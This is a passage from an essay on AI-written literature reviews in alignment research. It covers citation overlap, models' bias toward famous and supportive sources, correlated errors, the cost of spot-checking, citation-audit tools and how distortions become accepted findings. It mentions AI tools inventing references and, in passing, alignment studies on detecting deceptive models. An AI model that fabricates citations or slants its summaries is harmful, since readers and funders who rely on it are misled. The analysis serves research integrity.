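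A difference in length between two lists also lowers their Jaccard index. In the data that Rao and colleagues analysed, Google's deep-research tool gave 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41. Even if all 41 were among the 113, the index would be 36%. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) corrects for this by also dividing the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, which would give 100% here. The fame of the shared works matters too. *Homophily and missing links in citation networks* (2015) argues that two articles citing the same widely cited paper have less in common than two citing the same obscure one.

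The available measurements show very little overlap. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one tool the same prompt ten times and compared all 45 pairs of reports. The median overlap between cited web addresses was just over 1%, so two lists of 50 would share about one address. The overlap between named entities was higher, at 12%. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared different AI answer engines on the same prompts and found that cited addresses overlapped by 0.8% on average, with none shared in 84.9% of the comparisons.

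These results count against the idea that AI tools all return the same reference list, but they do not come from literature reviews. A review of a small academic field has far fewer suitable sources to choose from. Matching exact web addresses also understates the overlap, because one paper may have a preprint page, a journal page and several copies elsewhere.

None of these studies compares reviews of alignment research. A first test on other subjects would take little work, because Rao and colleagues' question set already contains answers from 23 models to the same 100 research questions in finance, science and technology. A test for alignment would need new reviews. Researchers could give several models the same question, run each model several times, and ask a few people to review it too. They could then match the cited works by title instead of web address and compare the overlap among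 the AI reviews with the overlap among the human ones.

They should also make the comparison in both directions, as *IdeaTaste* (2026) does for AI research proposals and human papers. Suppose four people from rival schools of thought each write a review, and every AI review resembles the same one of the four. Each AI review then has a close human match, with an overlap of, say, 50%. But if the other three human reviews overlap with their nearest AI review by only 5%, the average from the human side is

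(50% + 5% + 5% + 5%) / 4 ≈ 16%.

The AI reviews would look normal one at a time, yet together they would leave out most of the debate.

### The preference for well-known papers

The best evidence for a shared slant concerns the kind of work models cite. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references from memory. It suggested 274,951, and the researchers could match 116,939 of them to real works. About 90% of the matched works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The papers' own references were in the top 1% less than half as often.

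A model may remember famous papers more accurately, so that its obscure suggestions match no real paper and are left out of the count. Algaba and colleagues partly tested this by comparing the suggestions that matched real papers with an equal number of the most cited references that humans had chosen for each paper. The model's suggestions still had more citations.

A related study, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), used papers from AI conferences, which are closer to alignment research. The researchers removed the citations from each text and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 all favoured highly cited work, and the bias remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, number of authors and title length.

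Neither experiment let the models search, so both show what a model can contribute to a review without looking anything up. A deep-research tool could do better, or it could use its searches to find the same papers it would have cited without them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers on language processing, removed each sentence that contained a citation, and had six models write a replacement and name real papers to cite in it. When citing for the same purpose, such as supporting a claim, models chose works with up to about 4.5 times as many citations as the works people chose. When disagreeing with earlier work, the models cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people cited.

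The models' sentences also disputed or contrasted with the cited work less often than people's did, 11–17% of the time compared with 19%. The models replaced a person's critical sentence with a supportive one in 12.5–31.1% of cases, and a supportive sentence with a critical one in at most 7.6%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to these results. A language model labelled the sentences and agreed only moderately with three human annotators, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

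If several models review the literature on lie detectors, a shared habit of relying more on the original papers than on recent criticism could make all their reviews too favourable to the same method, even if their reference lists differ.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from many models to 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between answers, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

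That comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But neither study collected human answers, and people might also converge on a few metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, a metaphor people used long before AI.

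This work only suggests an effect on reviews. Two reviews of lie detectors would score as similar because both discuss lie detectors, so a study of the wording of AI-written reviews would need human reviews of the same question as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a user might get more varied reviews by asking for different ways of dividing up the field.

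### Whether models make the same mistakes

Similar mistakes in AI-written reviews matter more than similar wording. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to compare pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one set, which covered 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, which covered 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

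Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A researcher who asks the best model from each developer may therefore get opinions that are less independent than they hoped.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might fool people too. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

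*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can undermine a majority vote. When models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

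None of these tests involved writing a review. The closest evidence is Zyskind's study of unanswered questions, in which all six systems tended to make the questions sound partly settled. The systems shared this error about a literature, so a user who consulted all six would probably have got the same wrong impression from each.

### From similar reviews to a narrower field

If researchers choose projects from similar reviews, their projects may become more alike. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) offers a possible parallel. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63%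 narrower range of topics than other papers, and AI use was associated with a 22% fall in scientists' engagement with one another.

The study is weak evidence about AI-written reviews. Most of the AI in it was older machine learning used to analyse data, and the researchers excluded computer science. They think AI work gathers where data are plentiful, which is a different cause from a shared reading list. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole became 4.63% narrower. The possibility that a tool can help each user while making the group less varied still applies to reviews.

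Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, explain how this might happen. They compare science to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole crop vulnerable to the same disease. In what they call a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit their tools, and other approaches become less common. Their example predates the current AI boom. As online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because they are easier to run online.

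With so many new findings arriving, scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI. Messeri and Crockett also describe a monoculture of knowers, in which one AI standpoint replaces people with different training and experience. Their argument covers tools that summarize the literature, and they warn that readers may think such a tool has no standpoint.

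They argue from earlier research on how people think and work together, and did not measure AI-written reviews. If their argument holds for alignment, questions with benchmarks and many papers, such as how accurate a detector is, would crowd out questions that people mostly argue about in prose, such as whether a deceptive model would behave like the models in the tests.

### Why alignment may be more exposed

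Alignment has few reviews, so a handful of similar ones could supply most of what newcomers and grantmakers read. A large field has many reviewers, some of whom will disagree with any popular account. Alignment also has rival research programmes that disagree about which evidence counts. A reviewer who expects to detect deception by examining a model's inner workings and one who assumes that such methods will fail would choose different papers and interpret differently any that they both chose.

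A preference for famous work would reduce coverage of small programmes most. Arb Research's 800 or so links cover about 70 agendas, or roughly 11 links each. A review with 50 references cannot cite one work from every agenda, and a tool that chooses by fame will take several from the largest. Critiques on forums would also get less coverage, since they may have no citation count.

Anthropic's automated researchers showed a hint of convergence when nearly all their methods for reducing sycophancy used one established approach. But they all ran on the same model and read the same survey, so the result is weak evidence of what different models would do.

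In a small field, a researcher whose agenda is missing from a prominent public review may well notice and complain, which gives some protection against omissions. That protection doesn't extend to a private summary that a grantmaker orders from a deep-research tool, because outsiders don't see it.

### When agreement is a good sign

Reviews may also agree because they are right. Three competent reviewers who read the evidence on lie detectors should cite many of the same important papers and reach similar conclusions. Readers gain nothing when a review differs from the others because its author missed the main study.

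Human-written surveys also repeat one another, because authors find papers through earlier surveys. Authors also favour the work of people they know. In Liu and colleagues' data, 7–10% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with less than 1.6% for every model. An AI-written review could therefore introduce a researcher to work outside her circle. The field benefits less if AI-written reviews all cite the same famous papers, because human authors at least have different circles.

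Agreement alone cannot distinguish accurate reviews from reviews with a common bias. Suppose two AI reviews each give a yes-or-no verdict on 100 claims. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about

98% × 98% + 2% × 2% ≈ 96%

of the claims. Now suppose each is right only 90% of the time, and 8 of their 10 errors are the same. They will be right together on 88 claims and wrong together on 8, so they will again agree on 96.

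Measuring how often AI-written reviews are wrong about the same claims would help show whether they share a bias. Experts would first have to establish the right answers by reading the papers in full. If two reviews are each wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about only 1 claim in 100. If both were wrong about 8 in 100, that would point to a common bias, unless those claims are just hard. Human reviewers could help to settle that by judging the same claims without seeing the AI reviews, because hard claims should mislead them as well.

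The same method works for missing papers. Suppose experts list 40 papers that a review of lie detectors should include, and two AI reviews each miss 10. If the omissions were independent, both reviews would miss the same 2 or 3 papers. If they both miss the same 9, the second review includes only one of the 10 papers the first left out.

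## What a spot check costs and what it catches

A second AI-written review may leave out the same papers as the first, so a reader who doubts a review eventually has to open its sources. Readers seldom have time to open them all, so most do a spot check, comparing a sample of the claims with their sources and judging the rest of the review by the result. How much this protects them depends on the kind of error, because errors can take anywhere from a minute to days to find.

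### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

Suppose an AI-written review of lie detectors has 120 citations and reaches five main conclusions. A reader could ask five questions about it:

| Question | What the reader does | Time each | Time for the whole review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Searches for the title and opens the link | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Are its details right? | Compares the title, authors and year with the official record | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
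| Does it support the claim? | Reads the relevant part of the source | 10 minutes | 20 hours |
| Does the review weigh the evidence fairly? | Reads the main papers behind a conclusion side by side | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| What is missing? | Searches the literature again without using the review | 8 hours | 8 hours |

If these assumed times are right, a full check takes 49 hours, which is more than a working week and would use up much of the time that delegation saved.

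One measurement suggests that a minute is enough to check that a reference exists. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) gave 20 experts passages from machine-learning papers with a citation removed and asked them to find the missing paper within two minutes. The experts took 38.2 seconds on average and found the right paper 69.7% of the time. Someone checking a reference already has the title, so they should do better. But the researchers chose passages that clearly pointed to a single paper, and an old forum post may take longer to find.

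The estimate of ten minutes to check whether a source supports a claim is based on less evidence. Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, writes that verifying 200 citations in a doctoral thesis can take a supervisor weeks or months. At ten minutes each, it would take about 33 hours. The paper reports no measured times, so its estimate may be based on much closer reading, or may be too high.

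*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes software that checks manuscripts, including whether a journal has retracted any paper they cite. Human authors rarely check this, but a program can do it easily by looking up each paper's identifier in a database of more than 60,000 retractions. This would help less with an alignment review, because forum posts have no formal system of retraction.

It makes sense to start with the quick checks, whether a review's links work and lead to on-topic pages, but a review that passes them may still fail the slower check of whether those pages support its claims. When Onweller and colleagues let two models search more, the share of supported claims fell steeply, while the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%.

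### What a random sample shows

Suppose a share p of a review's claims is wrong and a reader checks n of them at random. The chance that she meets at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of a review's claims are wrong, a reader needs to check 59 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which takes nearly ten hours at ten minutes each. The figure of 59 is exact only for a very long review. In a review with 120 claims, 6 of them wrong, 47 checks are enough, because each correct claim the reader checks leaves a higher share of wrong ones among the rest.

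The number of checks needed depends heavily on the error rate. For human writing, *sciwrite-lint* cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Where such a rate occurs | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hypothetical | 299 |
| 5% | Hypothetical | 59 |
| 14.5% | Human authors, according to Mogull | 20 |
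| 23% | The best model tested by Onweller and colleagues | 12 |
| 46% | The median of the 11 leading commercial models in the same test | 5 |

If the rates in the last two rows are right, a spot check of an hour or two will nearly always expose an unreliable deep-research report.

A spot check is much worse at showing that a review is good than at showing that it is bad. If the reader checks 20 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 14%, because a review with that rate would pass such a check one time in twenty. In the 120-claim review, as many as 15 wrong claims could remain. That is close to Mogull's figure for human authors, so more than three hours of checking without finding an error shows only that the review's error rate is probably no higher than theirs.

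The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every error she comes across. If the errors are mostly of kinds that reviewers tend to miss, and she notices only half of them, a 5% error rate looks to her like 2.5%, and she needs 119 checks instead of 59.

### Checking the load-bearing claims first

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, though the conclusion may depend on a single one. Suppose 119 of the 120 claims are right, but the conclusion depends on the wrong one, such as a claim that a detector still worked on a model trained to evade it. A random sample of 20 would include that claim only 20/120 ≈ 17% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the reader would have to check 114 claims, which would take 19 hours.

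She could instead begin by listing the claims that the review's conclusions depend on. If there are 8, she can check them all in 80 minutes, and she will check the wrong one if it is on her list. Even if there were a one-in-four chance that she had left it off, she would have a 75% chance of checking it, in less than half the time that 20 random checks take.

The list is the weak point of this method, because a reader usually learns which evidence matters from the review itself. If the review mentions a failed test only in passing, or presents a shaky assumption as background, she may not list it. The list also depends on what she has to decide, so a newcomer choosing a project and a safety team choosing a monitoring method could rely on different sentences in the same review.

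A spot check is less likely to miss an important error if it combines targeted and random checks. If a review's conclusions depend on 8 claims, a reader with time for 20 checks could check those 8 and 12 others at random. Even if she found no errors among the 12, the error rate in the rest of the review could still be about 22%, but she could tolerate more errors there.

People disagree about how much weight to give an error that changes no conclusion. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one such dispute, over an audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health argues that the decision to retract a paper with a fabricated citation should depend on the citation's role in supporting the results. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both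 former medical journal editors, would retract any such paper, because its authors are responsible for everything in it.

An invented reference in a background paragraph of an AI-written review may not affect the conclusion, but it suggests that nobody looked up the references before publication. A reader who finds one has good reason to check more of the review than she had planned.

### Estimating what is missing

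A reader could confirm all 120 claims in the review and still not learn that it omitted the only failed replication. She needs a list of papers from another source to find the omission.

Two independent searches can provide an estimate of what both have missed, by comparing their results. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

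Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The larger search found 24 of the other's 30 papers, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant papers, the total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different papers, so about 4 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because there are so few papers. A standard approximation gives a 95% range that reaches about 55 papers, so between 0 and 9 could be missing. The estimate also doesn't measure how important the unseen papers are.

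The calculation works only if a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the other search. Two similar models break this rule because they tend to share errors. Both may find the same famous papers and miss the same forum posts, which makes the overlap too large. Suppose there really are 50 relevant papers and the searches still find 40 and 30:

| Papers on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Really unseen |
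|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 27 | 44 | 1 | 7 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

When the searches are more alike, they miss more of the same papers, and the estimate of how many are missing is lower. In the last row, the reader would conclude that she had found everything even though a fifth of the literature was missing.

Searches that are too different cause the opposite error. If one covers mainly journals and the other mainly forums, they might share only 6 papers, and the estimate would rise to 200. The two searches should therefore cover the same literature but use different methods to find papers. For example, a model could query search engines while a person follows the references and links from known critiques. Both searches also need the same rule for what counts as relevant.

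A reader without a day to spare can try a rougher test by listing ten works she already knows belong in the review and checking whether it includes them. If it includes only seven, it has probably missed many others too. Finding all ten is weaker evidence that the review is complete, because the works she knows are likely to be the easiest to find.

### Automated citation checkers

The link checker that Rao and colleagues gave to their models is 83 lines long. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 links that the checker could not classify, about 11% were neither live nor blocked. With 10–20% of links unclassified, a person checking a review with 120 links would need to open 12–24 of them, of which perhaps one to three would be bad.

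Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a more thorough tool. It extracts the title, authors and other details from each reference, searches the web for the work, and turns to Google Scholar and publishers' records if the evidence is unclear. It flags a reference as false if no such work exists or if the details do not match. The researchers tested it on references from real manuscripts, alongside general models and GPTZero, a commercial detection service:

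| Checker | False references caught, of 467 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' tool | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |

Suppose 4 of a review's 120 references are false. At these rates, the tool would take a little over two minutes, probably catch all four, and wrongly flag about six others. At three minutes each, the reader would need half an hour to look up those ten by hand, compared with six hours for all 120.

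But the researchers created both the tool and the test, and some other results are hard to explain. On another set of references, many of which they had deliberately altered, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 genuine references, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 3,364. Shi and colleagues observed that general models do not reliably search even when told to, which may partly explain this. The paper also calls the results on the two sets strongly consistent, but while GPTZero caught 72% of the false references in both, its false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%.

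Janse van Rensburg reports fewer false alarms from an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked up references in scholarly databases. The agent checked a thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the 1,212 references in 24 published papers. But it failed to verify about 8%, roughly 100 references, and the problems Janse van Rensburg lists account for at most 30 of those. A person would still have to look up the rest. Databases often lack technical reports and working papers, so the agent would probably fail to verify more references in an alignment review that relies on forum posts.

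Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. Shi and colleagues' tool does not attempt this check. Janse van Rensburg's agent cannot detect subtle misrepresentation because it reads only abstracts.

In *CiteGuard* (2025), Choi, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether a reference fits a claim written by a person. Every citation it accepted was correct, but it accepted only 16–17% of the correct ones when it saw abstracts and 36–38% when it saw full papers. It could reject a correct citation over small differences in terminology. If a review had 120 citations, all correct, a judge this strict would reject about 75 even with full papers, and the reader would have to check them. Newer models may judge better, but the result is a reason to suspect that automatic scoring, like that of Onweller's team, can make reports look worse than they are.

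CiteGuard itself has a different task, finding a paper that fits a claim whose citation is missing. On the passages that Press and colleagues collected, its best version chose the right paper 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Choi and colleagues report for people. A reader could compare its choice with the review's citation and look more closely where they differ, though a difference would not prove an error, because several papers may support the same claim. Accuracy also varied by field, with one version finding the right paper for about 60% of the computer-science passages but only 28% of the biomedical ones.

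*MuninAI* (2026), which presents a system for research groups, describes two newer checkers, CiteCheck and CiteTracer. CiteTracer separates whether a source exists from whether it supports a claim. This is sensible because a reader who sees the single label "verified" may think somebody has confirmed the claim when software has only found the paper.

### Whether readers open the citations

All these odds apply only if somebody opens the sources, and nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers do so when they read an AI-written review. Janse van Rensburg repeats an earlier finding that 80% of authors cite papers without reading them in full. The figure is second-hand and doesn't measure how readers behave, but people who skim the papers they cite themselves are unlikely to read a model's citations closely.

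Evidence from peer review is also indirect. Topaz's audit found references to nonexistent works in 2,810 published biomedical papers. Reviewers may have checked some references and still missed the fabrications, because 91% of the papers contained only one or two. If a paper has 50 references and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up ten at random will find it 20% of the time. If two are invented, the chance of finding at least one is 36%.

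In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz says that reviewers can't reasonably be expected to verify every reference, and that most people assume someone is checking. Because of this assumption, citations could raise trust even when nobody reads them. A reader who sees 120 links in a deep-research tool's report may assume that a person has followed them, when possibly no person has. Researchers could test this by showing people the same text with and without citations, asking how much they trust it, and recording which links they open.

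### How an expert missed an invented reference

Topaz began the audit after an invented reference got into his own work, an incident he described to the Chinese reporter 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). He had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent sources, so he checked all the citations, and the text went through several rounds of revision and further checks. The journal's editor then questioned one reference, which the tool had inserted and which cited a work that did not exist.

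Other accounts differ in the details. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes the text as Topaz's latest research and says the journal's questions came a few weeks after he submitted it. CBS News calls it a scientific paper and reports that the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. All three accounts say the AI tool added the reference and Topaz learned of it from the journal.

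None of them explains how he missed it. The tool may have added the reference during a later round of polishing, after he had checked the list. Or he may have seen the reference and found it too plausible to look up. Topaz told 林 that invented references often name real, well-known researchers in the field and have believable titles and dates.

Under either explanation, the existence check takes longer than it seems. If a model edits the text after the check, somebody has to check the references again, and three rounds on a list of 120 would take six hours by hand. A program that compares two versions of a document can avoid most of this repeated work by listing every new or changed reference. Because invented references can look plausible, the checker has to look up each work, even if she thinks she recognises it.

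Topaz's audit used lookups of this kind. He told ThePrint that, at its core, the audit checked whether each work appeared in four databases, which cover more than 250 million works. The scale of the audit made false alarms a problem. It covered 97.1 million references, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, compared with roughly 4,000 fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications the audit missed.

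More editing does not necessarily help. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum says that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 faulty quotations. An editor can improve a sentence many times without comparing it with its source, so the number of people who worked on a review is poor evidence that any of them checked it.

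### Where checking is cheap

The case for early delegation relies on the claim that errors in reviews are cheap to check. Whether that is true depends on the kind of distortion:

| Distortion | What an adequate check takes | Is it cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Minutes with software, plus a few lookups by hand | Yes, so there is no need to sample |
| Wrong details | Minutes for published papers, longer for forum posts | Mostly |
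| Misattributed citations | 80 minutes for eight load-bearing claims, 20 hours for all 120 | Only for the most important claims |
| Selective framing | Hours per conclusion, from someone who knows the field | No |
| Missing papers | A day or more for a separate search, with an uncertain result | No |
| Homogenization | Several reviews, and experts to judge the same claims | No, and one review is not enough to detect it |

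Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". A reader with the cited paper open can usually detect a misattributed citation, so this is too pessimistic about that kind of error. It is fair about selective framing and omission, which no checker described here is designed to find.

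The cost also depends on who does the checking. If ten readers of a public review each check 20 random claims, they spend about 33 hours in total, and the chance that at least one of them reaches a given wrong claim is

1 − (100/120)¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

The person who commissioned the review could check all 120 claims in 20 hours and be certain to reach any that were distorted. She could then publish a list of the claims she had checked, with the passage that supports each one. If she had time to check only some of them, the list would still help, because readers could start with the claims she had not checked.

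## Whether errors in reviews become accepted findings

A wrong claim that a spot check misses can stay in the literature after people stop reading the review it came from. A researcher cites the review in a paper, other people cite the paper, and a few years later newcomers learn the claim as background knowledge. Much of the evidence about how this happens comes from medicine and predates language models.

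### How repetition makes a claim look settled

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one belief through the medical literature. The belief was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, the muscles produce beta-amyloid, which injures them. Beta-amyloid is a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the English-language papers in the PubMed index that addressed this belief and mapped which papers cited which.

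According to the summary in Good Authority's *bias in citation networks*, the map contained 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief. A path is a chain of citations, such as a paper that cites a review that cites an experiment.

Paths multiply much faster than evidence does. Imagine ten generations of papers with three papers in each, where every paper cites all three from the generation before. That makes 30 papers and 81 citations, but

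3¹⁰ = 59,049

different paths lead from the newest generation to the oldest. If only the three oldest papers contain an experiment, a reader could follow citations for years and keep arriving at the same three experiments.

Greenberg identified three distortions that gave the belief more authority than its evidence justified. An AI-written review could introduce any of them:

| Distortion | What it means | Example in a review of lie detectors |
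|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors pass over papers that weaken or refute the belief | The review cites the original detectors and omits the failed follow-up |
| Amplification | Papers with no data on the belief spread it further | The review repeats that detectors work, without any new test |
| Invention | Among other things, citation alone turns a hypothesis into a fact | A paper suggests that detectors might work on larger models, and the review cites it as showing that they do |

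Every literature review amplifies claims by repeating them without testing them. This does no harm if the review also reports the contrary evidence and presents hypotheses as hypotheses. Language models seem prone to leave out the contrary evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models replaced people's critical citations with supportive ones far more often than the reverse.

The ten most authoritative papers in Greenberg's network all supported the belief, but only four contained primary data. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, notes that four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory, and that two of these used the same data without citing each other. A reviewer who counted those two as separate evidence would have been overconfident even if she had described both correctly. The blog also reports that the distortions extended to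 grant applications. Funders of alignment research who rely on reviews could face the same problem.

One belief cannot show how common the pattern is, but there is at least one similar case. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation map of research on surgery to remove lung tumours that have spread from the bowel. The map covered 51 follow-up studies and the other papers they cited, 72 in all. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned whether it worked received only two citations. Researchers may have had good reasons to ignore that article, so its low citation count doesn't prove bias. But both cases show that researchers can build apparent agreement through citation without AI.

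### How missing negative results do the same

Repeating a claim would mislead readers less if they also heard about the tests that failed to support it. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of what happens when readers don't hear about those tests. They call it "canonization" when a research community starts to treat a claim as a fact. One sign, they write, is that the claim appears in review papers and textbooks without any alternative hypothesis. Reviews therefore show that a claim has been accepted, and they probably also help it gain acceptance.

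In the model, researchers test one claim over and over. Even if the claim is false, each test supports it with probability α, the false positive rate. The researchers publish all the supporting results but only a share r of the negative ones. The proportion of published tests that support the false claim is then

α / (α + (1 − α) × r).

Suppose it is false that lie detectors keep working on models trained against them, but 20% of the tests still come out positive. If researchers run 25 tests, 5 will typically be positive and 20 negative. Someone who saw every result would find that 20% of them support the claim. If researchers publish only one negative result in ten, she sees 5 positives and 2 negatives, so the share rises to

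0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If she reads a review that omits half of the published negatives, she sees 5 positives and 1 negative, so 83% of the results she sees are positive. The model does not include reviews, so this last step is an addition to it.

Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials in which close to one in ten negative results were published as negative, so that rate is less pessimistic than it may sound. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results as positive, but only 3 of the 24 with negative results as negative. Another 5 of those 24 appeared as if they were positive.

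The model also describes how each result changes a reader's mind. Suppose tests of a true claim come out positive 60% of the time. A reader who does not know that results are missing should multiply her odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3 for each positive result and by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for each negative one. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the claim is true, she ends up here:

| What she reads | Positive results | Negative results | Share positive | Her final belief |
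|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test | 5 | 20 | 20% | Below 0.01% |
| The published tests | 5 | 2 | 71% | 87% |
| A review that omits one published negative | 5 | 1 | 83% | 93% |

Most of the damage happens before anyone writes the review. The review's omission adds only six percentage points to the reader's confidence, but that takes her past 90%, the weaker of the two standards of acceptance that Nissen and colleagues use in most of their examples. Whether she crosses that threshold depends on the numbers chosen here, though a review will often reach its readers when a question is close to being settled.

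A reader who knew that nine out of ten negative results never appear could correct for the missing ones. She would conclude from the same seven published tests that the claim had about a 2% chance of being true, while a reader who did not know would put the chance at 87%. To make the same correction for the review, she would need to know how many negative results it had left out.

Waiting for more evidence may not help either. With these error rates, belief in the false claim tends to rise whenever fewer than about 40% of negative results reach the reader. A positive result triples the reader's odds that the claim is true, while a negative one only halves them, so her belief can rise even when most of the results she sees are negative. Nissen and colleagues found that when a quarter of the tests of a false claim came out positive and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published,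 demanding more evidence increased the chance that the community would accept the claim.

Two results from the model are more reassuring. True claims are almost never rejected, because unpublished negative results push belief upwards. False claims are accepted much less often if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, which is plausible because a result that contradicts common belief is newsworthy. Nissen and colleagues give an example from evolutionary biology, where the first papers on a supposed link between bodily symmetry and mating success all reported strong effects, and later papers increasingly found none.

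This protection works only if readers hear about the late negative results. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to cite older criticism than people do, so an AI-written review could miss the results that should reopen the question.

This simple model assumes that every test has the same error rates and that the community acts as a single reader who updates perfectly. It also doesn't specify which results count as positive, and in alignment these could be findings of risk or findings that a safeguard works. An experiment in which an AI model deceives its developers will probably attract more attention than one that finds no deception. Missing negative results could therefore make the field too alarmed about some risks as well as too confident in some safeguards.

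### Invented references in the published record

A program can't easily count slanted summaries, so researchers have audited the published record for invented references instead. A sentence with an invented reference may still be true. But authors, reviewers and editors should all be able to catch such a reference, so the number published is a rough measure of how well their checks work.

Topaz's audit, published in *The Lancet*, covered 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

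Review articles included false citations 57% more often than other papers (16.7 cases per 10,000 compared with 10.6). Reviews usually cite more works, which gives them more chances to include a false one, so this does not mean that their authors were less careful. The higher rate still matters to people who read reviews instead of the original papers.

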